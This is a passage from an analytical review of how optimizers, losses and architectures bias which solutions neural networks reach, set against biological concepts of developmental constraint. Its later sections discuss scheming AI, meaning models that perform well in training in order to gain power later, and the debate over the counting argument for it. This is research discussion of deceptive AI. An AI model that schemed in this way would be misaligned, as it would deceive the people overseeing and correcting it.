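| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

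Pakman and colleagues concluded that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. In most of their comparisons, the gap in error between random and trained networks does shrink in percentage points, with exceptions such as a deeper network on MNIST, for which it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. On MNIST, though, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the optimizer's advantage grew when measured as a ratio. The study also matched networks by training accuracy and not by loss, so it does not fully separate optimizer bias from loss preference.

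In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used larger datasets and compared networks at low training loss. This is closer to the comparison we need. They estimated how much of parameter space belongs to each combination of training loss and test performance. The most common kind of low-loss network generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD. According to the 2026 published version, this advantage was greater in narrower networks. Pakman and colleagues note that the advantage disappeared in one of the examples when the network was wide enough.

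An optimizer's bias can thus hurt generalization as well as help it. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* gives another example. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it starts to do well on new data. The study found that gradient-based optimizers can trap such a network in solutions that do not generalize, and that a sampling-based optimizer avoided the delay.

### Changing only the optimizer

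Random sampling is impractical for large networks, but researchers can train the same network on the same loss with different optimizers. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports an early comparison, in which researchers trained the same image classifier with 11 gradient methods and 2 others. With every method, the classifier generalized far better than a linear model, which the researchers took as a sign that the loss matters more than the optimizer. However, a linear model is a low standard, so the optimizers could all beat it and still differ greatly from one another.

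In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) compared how much networks forget when trained with SGD, AdamW or Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how changing one parameter affects the gradients of others. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels rearranged differently. They tuned each optimizer separately and started all three from the same parameters in each of ten repetitions. Networks trained with Shampoo had the lowest average error across the three tasks because they forgot less of the earlier ones. Their internal representations also took up fewer dimensions.

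In another experiment, a network learned two digits at a time, with a single pass through each pair. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, whereas with Shampoo it still recognized some of the earlier digits. Reducing Adam's step size did not remove the difference.

The loss on the last pair does not include the earlier digits, so a network that has forgotten them can have the same loss as one that has not. This makes forgetting useful for detecting optimizer bias. But Pascanu and colleagues did not compare networks with equal final losses, and in the first experiment they used test error to decide when to stop. Some of the difference between optimizers may therefore reflect how far each one reduced the loss. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution on method.

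They also show that the line between optimizer and architecture depends partly on how one describes a network. With small steps, an optimizer that multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight's size has much the same effect as an architecture that makes each weight the square of a parameter. An experimenter who calls the architecture fixed could have made either change.

### Comparisons on language models

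Most comparisons of optimizers on language models measure how quickly each one lowers the loss. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image classifiers, starting both optimizers from the same parameters. With equal amounts of data, Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal running time, Muon did better on images and AdamW did better on language, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time.

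Tuning also affected the comparison. With only one setting, chosen at random from a fixed list for each optimizer, the expected shortfall from the best result was 13.66 per cent for Muon and 7.52 per cent for AdamW. Tuning one optimizer more carefully than the other can therefore create a difference unrelated to either optimizer's bias toward particular solutions.

The result can also depend on when training stops. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) reports that Muon is typically fast only early in training. Its steps stay the same size as it approaches a solution, so it tends to overshoot. The study's language-model experiments suggest switching to AdamW later in training.

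To find an optimizer bias, researchers need models with equal loss. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters on text from several sources, such as mathematics and code. They compared standard optimizers with their own, also called Nexus, which takes a small step for each of several sources in turn and passes the total movement to an optimizer such as AdamW. This favours parameters where the gradients of different sources point in similar directions.

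The models reached nearly the same training loss, but those trained with Nexus did better on other tasks. At 3 billion parameters, the loss on unfamiliar kinds of text was 0.012 lower, and accuracy improved by 15 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 4 per cent on a programming test. A simplified model suggests why. Suppose the loss for each source is a bowl of curvature a, and the bottoms of these bowls have variance σ². With K sources in training, the expected loss on a new source exceeds the training loss by

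aσ² / K

If a = 1 and K = 4, halving σ² from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces this excess from 0.1 to 0.05. Two solutions with the same training loss can therefore differ on new sources.

The Nexus results are the most direct evidence here that language models with almost the same loss can differ in ability. The small remaining difference in loss could account for some of the gain. Nexus was built to have this bias, so the experiment does not show how much ordinary optimizers differ. A designer could also add a similar preference to the loss, and it would then count as a loss preference.

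*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, warns that two optimizers may reach similar loss on held-out text and still produce models that behave differently on other tasks. It adds that prompt wording, or test questions leaked into the training data, can also affect results on those tasks. A difference of a few points on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of optimizer bias.

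An optimizer's influence may remain after training ends. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* found that models pretrained with Adam did worse when fine-tuned with Muon instead of Adam. The gap shrank with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. The damage increased with the strength of the updates, so it may depend on how far Muon moves the parameters as well as on which solutions it is biased toward.

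### Changing only the loss

Adding training examples changes the loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that networks trained on the original data together with new, wrongly labelled examples fitted the original data but generalized poorly, and that they occupied much smaller regions of parameter space than ordinary solutions. Gradient descent can therefore reach bad solutions when the loss favours them. The fact that it usually doesn't find them fits the volume hypothesis, but gradient descent could also be biased against them.

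Another option is to change the loss and keep the optimizer the same. Mingard and colleagues trained their digit classifier with Adagrad and continued for 64 passes after it had fitted the data. The average test error was 1.53 per cent with squared error and 2.63 per cent with cross-entropy. But they typically scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 for squared error and left them between 0 and 255 for cross-entropy. Larger inputs change the gradients, so the loss may not be the only cause of the difference.

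Changing both the loss and the optimizer can show whether their effects depend on each other. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studied transformers on a task made of several related patterns. With squared error, SGD seemed to learn what the patterns had in common, while Muon seemed to miss it. With cross-entropy, neither optimizer seemed to learn a shared representation. This might mean that SGD's preference for shared representations depends on the loss function, but SGD's loss value eventually exploded with cross-entropy, so the training may simply have failed.

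In many language models, weight decay is part of the optimizer, although it looks like the easiest part of the loss to add or remove. *IMU-1* (2026), a project on small language models, reports a training loss of 3.250 with AdamW, 3.156 after a switch to a variant of Muon, and 3.125 after the addition of cautious weight decay. With cautious weight decay, the optimizer shrinks a parameter only if its step is already moving that parameter towards zero. Adding it therefore changes the optimizer and leaves the loss function the same. The switch from AdamW also involved larger step sizes, so it changed more than the update rule.

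The effect of weight decay also depends on the step size, and *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) varied the two together in its language-model experiments. The paper shows that running one version of Muon with weight decay is equivalent to optimizing an objective that changes during training. Removing the decay from that version would therefore change both the optimizer's rule and the equivalent objective.

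A cleaner test would be to train the network with and without the penalty as an explicit term in the loss, using at least two optimizers and tuning each one for both losses. If the optimizers reached different solutions without the penalty and the same one with it, the penalty would explain the agreement. If their solutions still differed with the penalty, at the same total loss, the difference would be due to optimizer bias. Each run would also have to continue long enough for a weak penalty to take effect.

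## Which distinctions carry over to training

Before applying the biological distinctions to neural networks, we have to decide which part of training corresponds to development. Published comparisons between evolution and machine learning differ on this.

In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) treat the algorithms that researchers publish each year as an evolving population. They use "development" to mean everything that turns an algorithm's written description into a trained model, including programming and training, so the optimizer is part of development.

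In 2002 Kording had to write separate code to calculate a network's loss and its gradients, and any mismatch was likely to ruin the model. Software now derives the gradients from the loss automatically, which Kaznatcheev and Kording call a "deconstraint". In Richardson and Chipman's classification, the original problem would be a selective constraint, because the mismatched programs existed and failed. Kaznatcheev and Kording acknowledge that their account is qualitative. It explains the history of a research field rather than the outcome of a training run.

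Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, compares single steps instead. Frank writes the change in a population's average traits, or in a network's parameters, as

change = M × f + b + noise

The force f is the slope of fitness or performance. The matrix M contains the variances and covariances of the traits in evolution, and describes how the optimizer rescales the gradient in training. The term b covers momentum and other changes that do not come directly from the force. If an optimizer rescaled its gradient by the matrix M for heat and acid tolerance in the earlier example, and the slopes were the same, its parameters would change exactly as those traits did under selection.

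The shared form suggests that the optimizer corresponds to developmental bias. It does not show that the two matrices have similar causes, because Frank presents the law as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis. A population's covariances also reflect past selection.

The architecture is a closer match for the genotype–phenotype map. It determines which function each setting of the parameters computes, much as development determines which organism a genotype builds. The physicist Ard Louis co-authored the biomorph simulations, the RNA study and the study that trained a digit classifier a million times. All three examine how unevenly such maps distribute their outputs. The optimizer has no single counterpart in biology, because it both produces each change and uses the loss to do so.

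### Production and sorting in a single step

Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and selection acts on them afterwards. In gradient descent, the loss determines the direction of each change before the optimizer makes it. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives another reason to doubt the analogy with evolution. What an animal learns disappears when it dies, and differences in reproduction then shift the balance of traits only slightly, whereas each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step left.

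Even so, a process with separate production and sorting can closely resemble gradient descent, as Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) show in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. Their procedure adds a small random number to every parameter and recalculates the loss. It keeps the change if the loss has not risen. If the loss has risen by ΔL, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔL), so a higher β makes the test stricter. They proved that, for any architecture, as the random changes become very small, the average of many runs follows gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes.

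The strictest version of the test rejects every mutation that raises the loss. In a network with one parameter, half of the mutations go uphill and are rejected. The other half go downhill by 0.8σ on average, so the average move over all mutations is 0.4σ downhill. Gradient descent moves in the same direction without first producing the rejected mutations.

Individual runs can still end in different places. The earlier loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², for example, is zero everywhere on a line. From (0, 0), gradient descent always ends at (1, 2). With σ = 0.001 and β = 100, runs of random mutation also end at (1, 2) on average, but they can drift along the line. After a million mutations, their end points have a standard deviation of about 1 in that direction.

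Whitelam and colleagues' comparison of training methods was not about constraints, but its result helps explain why the distinction between generative and selective constraint fails within a run of gradient descent. Biologists apply this distinction by looking for variants that arose and died, and gradient descent leaves no such variants.

Carlsmith (2023) discusses a case of this kind in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI models might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. Some training methods maximize a score called reward instead of minimizing a loss. Suppose a model aims to collect gold coins within each training episode. It would earn more reward if it aimed to collect them over all time, because it would then have a reason to do whatever training rewards. Carlsmith points out that SGD cannot jump to the new goal. To reach it, tiny changes in that direction have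 to increase the reward, and it is not clear that they would, though Carlsmith does not rule it out. If they do not, the model will lack the new goal because of the slope of the reward, even though no model with that goal ever arose and scored badly.

Comparing solutions of equal loss restores part of the distinction. If two solutions have the same loss, the loss's ranking cannot explain why training reaches one more often than the other. Carlsmith makes a similar separation between "contributors to reward" and "extra criteria". Simplicity would be a contributor to reward if a simple goal freed some parameters for other uses and so raised the reward. It would be an extra criterion if training favoured simple goals even when they did not affect the reward. In the terms used here for neural networks, a contributor to reward is a loss preference, while an extra criterion comes from the optimizer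 or the architecture.

However, the loss also shapes the path towards solutions that it ranks equally. Suppose we multiply the loss in the line example by e^(w₁), which is always positive. The new loss is zero on exactly the same line, so its solutions remain tied. But with the same architecture and optimizer, gradient descent with very small steps from (0, 0) now ends at about (−0.55, 2.77) instead of (1, 2). A comparison at equal loss can therefore show that the ranking did not determine the outcome, but not that the optimizer alone did.

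Production and sorting are separate steps when designers train many networks and keep only some. If a lab trains 100 networks and keeps the one that does best on new data, a type of solution may be missing because no run produced it or because the lab discarded it. The lab can search the discarded networks for that type, as a biologist searches embryos for failed variants. Kaznatcheev and Kording similarly suggest that, for their population of algorithms, rejected conference papers could show which ideas did not survive.

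### Components that depend on one another

Internal selection keeps the notochord's signal at a working level because the rest of the embryo depends on it. Components of a network can also depend on one another. In the earlier network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1).

In a network at (1, 1), changing the sign of a alone raises the loss from 0 to 2, so the loss favours a positive a as long as b is positive. But it does not favour positive parameters in general, because a network with both parameters negative does equally well. Whether the loss favours a component depends on whether we hold the other components fixed or compare whole solutions.

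Gradient descent with small steps cannot switch between the two solutions, because any continuous path from a = 1 to a = −1 passes through a = 0, where the loss is ½. Adding a second unit, so that the output is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, removes this barrier. With the loss staying at zero, the second unit can gradually come to produce the whole output while the first shrinks to zero, and the first can then grow back with both signs reversed while the second shrinks. Wimsatt and Schank likewise suspected that duplicate genes and back-up processes make entrenched parts of an organism easier to change. The zero-loss path does not guarantee a switch, though, because the gradient is zero along it and so does not move the optimizer.

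The same reasoning suggests an experiment on larger networks. Researchers could remove a component to see whether the present network depends on it, then continue training with all the other parameters free to change. If the network reached the same loss without rebuilding the component, that loss would not require it. If the network rebuilt the component every time, the result would be harder to interpret, because the remaining parts might lead training back to the old solution. Training from many new starting points would help distinguish a general preference for the component from the influence of those remaining parts.

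"Internal selection" is therefore a misleading name for the effect in gradient descent, where no variants arise and die. Changes to one component raise the loss because of the state of the others, so we could call the effect a conditional loss preference.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The distinction between constraints on form and constraints on adaptation needs less adjustment. Training loss replaces fitness, but a network's form can mean its parameters, its internal workings or its behaviour on new inputs, so we have to specify which.

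In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, for example, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) trained a network to balance a pole on a moving platform, once with gradient descent and once with a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm copies the best networks of each generation with random changes. Both methods produced networks that kept the pole upright for the full 1,000 time steps in all 50 test episodes.

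Midler and Pan Vazquez then gave the networks 10,000 randomly chosen combinations of position, speed and angle. The distributions of the networks' responses differed by up to 12.5 percentage points at some level of force. The networks agreed much more often than chance on whether to push left or right, so their strategies overlapped. The random combinations may also include many that a well-balanced pole never reaches, where two networks could differ without any effect on their scores.

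An optimizer constrains adaptation if it keeps the training loss higher than it needs to be. In the network with parameters a and b, gradient descent that starts at (0, 0) never moves because both gradients are zero, so the loss stays at ½ although solutions with zero loss exist. In the line example, gradient descent constrains only form, because it always reaches zero loss but ends at just one of the available solutions from any given start.

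Researchers can test this distinction more directly in networks than in animals. They can construct a solution that training never finds and calculate its loss, whereas Amundson saw little hope of learning how well a vertebrate with two upper-limb bones would have done. A constraint on form that does not raise training loss may still matter to a designer, because it may be harmful or useful after training.

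A reader's reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives an example of how a designer can act on this distinction. Researchers trained a model to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The model learned to go right rather than to find the coin, since both strategies earned the same reward. Moving the coin in about 2 per cent of training episodes was enough to correct this, because the new episodes changed the loss so that the two strategies no longer scored the same.

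### Limits of a design and commitments of a run

A network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ cannot multiply its two inputs, whatever its parameters. This limit applies to every run, with any loss and any optimizer. It is universal among networks of this design but local among architectures in general, since others can multiply. Calling a constraint universal or local therefore requires a reference class in machine learning, as it does for palms.

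Other restrictions apply to a single run. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of training. It describes two extremes in terms of "circuits", parts of a network that each perform a particular task.

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | Can end in quite different solutions | End in similar solutions |
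| Circuits that form early | Persist | Often give way to new ones |
| Inspecting the model halfway | Predicts what the final model will be like | May mislead |
| Predicting which solution wins | Requires following the order of learning | Can rely on a fixed measure, such as simplicity |

Hebbar and Hubinger did not claim to know which extreme is closer to the truth. They suspected that these properties go together but had no proof. In particular, they left open whether models that are consistent between runs are also less consistent over time.

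Menser's two measures of universality fit these two kinds of consistency, though this match is an inference. Scope corresponds to the share of runs in which a feature appears, and bindingness to how well the feature survives further training. A feature that appears in every run could still be easy to remove, and one that appears in a single run could be almost impossible to remove, as with the choice between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the small network.

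The evidence suggests that path dependence varies with the training method. In the discussion of Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one researcher reported that induction heads, circuits that help a language model continue repeated sequences, form at around the same point in models of many sizes and several designs. Another replied that reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, often gives quite different results from different random starts, and therefore proposed treating path dependence as a property of each training process, which designers could try to change.

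Gronich and Vardi (2026) found that when Adam is used with some step-size schedules, the gradients from early in training fix the relative step sizes of the parameters from then on. The local commitment here lies in the optimizer's stored averages as well as in the network.

Midler and Pan Vazquez found that a network's starting parameters can matter even when they don't improve its performance before training. They bred networks for their ability to learn. In each generation they trained copies of the networks with gradient descent and scored the copies, but passed on the parents' parameters from before training, with random changes. After 2,000 generations, the networks could balance a pole for only about 5 time steps without further training, no better than untrained ones. On another task, sorting items such as birds and fish into categories, 4,000 generations of breeding cut the training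 a network needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148.

The order of learning also changed. Ordinary networks learned to separate plants from animals before birds from fish, but the representations of the most highly bred networks did not develop in this order. This is good evidence that starting parameters affect the course of training, but weaker evidence for lasting path dependence, because the networks all reached the same target loss and the experiment does not show that their final behaviour differed.

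Networks that grow are more like embryos. *Continual Embodied Learning Using Developmental Braitenberg Vehicles* (Alicea, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2021) describes simple simulated vehicles whose networks gain cells and connections over time. Each addition limits the layouts that can follow, which the paper calls path dependency. Most networks keep the same layout throughout training, so this kind of limit does not apply to them.

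Path dependence affects whether safety checks made early in training remain valid. If early circuits persist, researchers can examine a model while it is still fairly simple and expect the result to hold later, but if training often replaces those circuits, an early check may reveal little about the finished model. Carlsmith likewise leaves open whether the order in which SGD builds a model's goals has a lasting influence or whether enough further training removes the goals that arose first.

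### Preferences, restrictions and time

Machine learning has its own version of the distinction between a bias and an absolute limit. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* contrasts restriction biases, which exclude some solutions, with preference biases, which favour some solutions over others. Mitchell generally recommends a preference bias, because a restriction may exclude the right solution.

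Andrew Gordon Wilson makes a similar case in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). A designer can let a model fit complicated curves, rather than only straight lines, and penalize the terms that make the curves bend. The fitted curve then stays nearly straight unless the data require it to bend. Wilson argues that large networks can likewise generalize well because they combine great flexibility with a soft preference for simple solutions.

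We cannot tell from the distinction between bias and restriction whether the loss or the optimizer is responsible. A penalty on curves is part of the loss, but gradient descent can favour small parameters without one. Restrictions can come from the architecture, which excludes some functions, or from an optimizer that freezes certain parameters, which excludes every solution that would require changing them.

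Belrose and Pope describe an experiment that distinguishes a preference from a restriction. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded an image classifier for doing badly on a separate set of images. The networks fitted almost all the training images but classified fewer than 53 per cent of new ones correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5 per cent. This architecture therefore does contain solutions that generalize badly, often close to the path that SGD takes, and an optimizer can reach them with a different loss. Ordinary training is biased against them, at least from its usual starting points.

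More restarts, like a search through more embryos, can reveal a solution that training seldom finds, but not one that the architecture excludes. The restarts have to use different starting parameters. In the line example, gradient descent always ends at (1, 2) from (0, 0), but it reaches other points on the line from other starts. If every restart began at (0, 0), a bias across starting points would look like an absolute limit.

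Longer training has less predictable effects. In a population, more time gives rare mutations more chances to arise. In Whitelam and colleagues' procedure, longer training also spreads the runs further along a line of equal loss, and quadrupling the number of mutations doubles the spread. Gradient descent stops moving once it reaches the line, so more time does not weaken its bias. If the loss includes a small penalty, more time gradually replaces the effect of the starting point with a loss preference.

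Extra training might strengthen a bias. Carlsmith mentions networks that classify every training example correctly but do badly on new ones, then improve as training continues. One explanation is that the optimizer's biases have had more time to take effect. Another is that the loss was still falling, as it can after the last classification error disappears. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the loss during the later stage.

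### What counting solutions can predict

A bias also needs a baseline, and a dispute over AI safety shows how much the baseline matters. Carlsmith uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training as a way of gaining power. A schemer and an honest model could have the same training loss, so one couldn't tell from the loss alone which of them training had produced.

One argument for expecting schemers is that many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme, whereas an honest model needs a fairly specific goal. In the strict version of this argument, training picks at random among models that score well, so it will probably pick a schemer. Carlsmith does not rely on this version, because training might favour one kind of model over another, and gives more weight to a "hazy" version in which the number of possible schemers is a reason to take scheming seriously. Carlsmith put the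 probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a somewhat better-than-human model with coherent goals, trained by methods common in 2023.

Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalize. They consider a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers for other pairs. Yet networks do learn to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that we cannot assume training is equally likely to pick each possible solution, and they put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

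Their example is a convincing argument against counting all functions equally. Several readers answered that we should count parameter settings instead, because simple functions correspond to more of them. Suppose 100 binary parameters encode a rule. If the rule fixes 20 of them, the other 80 are free, which gives 2⁸⁰ settings. If it fixes 60, only 40 are free, which gives about a trillion times fewer settings. Counting settings can therefore predict that networks generalize, just as counting RNA sequences predicted which shapes are common.

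Nobody knows how to count the parameter settings that produce schemers or those that produce honest models. Success on ordinary tests suggests that a network has not merely memorized its examples, but it does not rule out scheming, because a schemer would also have a reason to answer new examples correctly. Belrose and Pope's comparison therefore undermines the strict counting argument but does not by itself support a figure as low as 0.1 per cent.

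Carlsmith gives another reason why counting goals could mislead. Even if schemer-like goals outnumbered the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, training could overcome that ratio in 100 steps if each step halved the remaining possibilities. The numbers are invented, and the calculation works only if something in training favours the honest models. If both kinds of model have equal loss, that advantage has to come from the architecture, the optimizer or the starting parameters.

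The choice of baseline is a general problem, as *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) shows with a puzzle in geometry. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it is 1/3 if we choose the chord's end points at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until we specify how we draw the chord. In the discussion of the post, its author adds that perhaps only a tiny share of all possible genomes for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would build legs, but evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs.

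For neural networks, the least arbitrary baseline is the distribution from which a designer draws the starting parameters, because it is part of the training procedure. Researchers can measure architecture bias as the probability of each function under this distribution, before training. They can then measure optimizer bias by comparing networks at equal loss, though the result depends on how they match the losses, as the disagreement between Chiang's and Peleg's teams showed.

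The table shows whether each distinction carries over to networks trained by gradient descent. Unless otherwise noted in the last column, these judgments are inferences from the published results.

| Distinction | Verdict | What it requires in training | Already in print? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative or selective | Fails within a run, but works for a set of runs from which designers choose | A record of discarded runs; within a run, comparisons at equal loss recover only part of it | The merging of the two steps, but not its use for constraints |
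| Internal selection | Needs changing | A test of whether the loss favours a component in general or only given the other components | No; an inference from small examples |
| Form or adaptation | Carries over well | Training loss as the measure of adaptation, and a clear choice of what counts as form | Experiments that fit it, but not the comparison itself |
| Universal or local | Needs changing | Separate measures of how many runs share a feature and how long it persists | Path dependence, but not its match with scope and bindingness |
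| Bias or limit | Carries over | A stated architecture, range of starting points and length of training | Yes, as preference and restriction biases |
| Choice of baseline | Carries over | A stated distribution of parameters or functions, or a second optimizer | Yes, in the dispute over counting |
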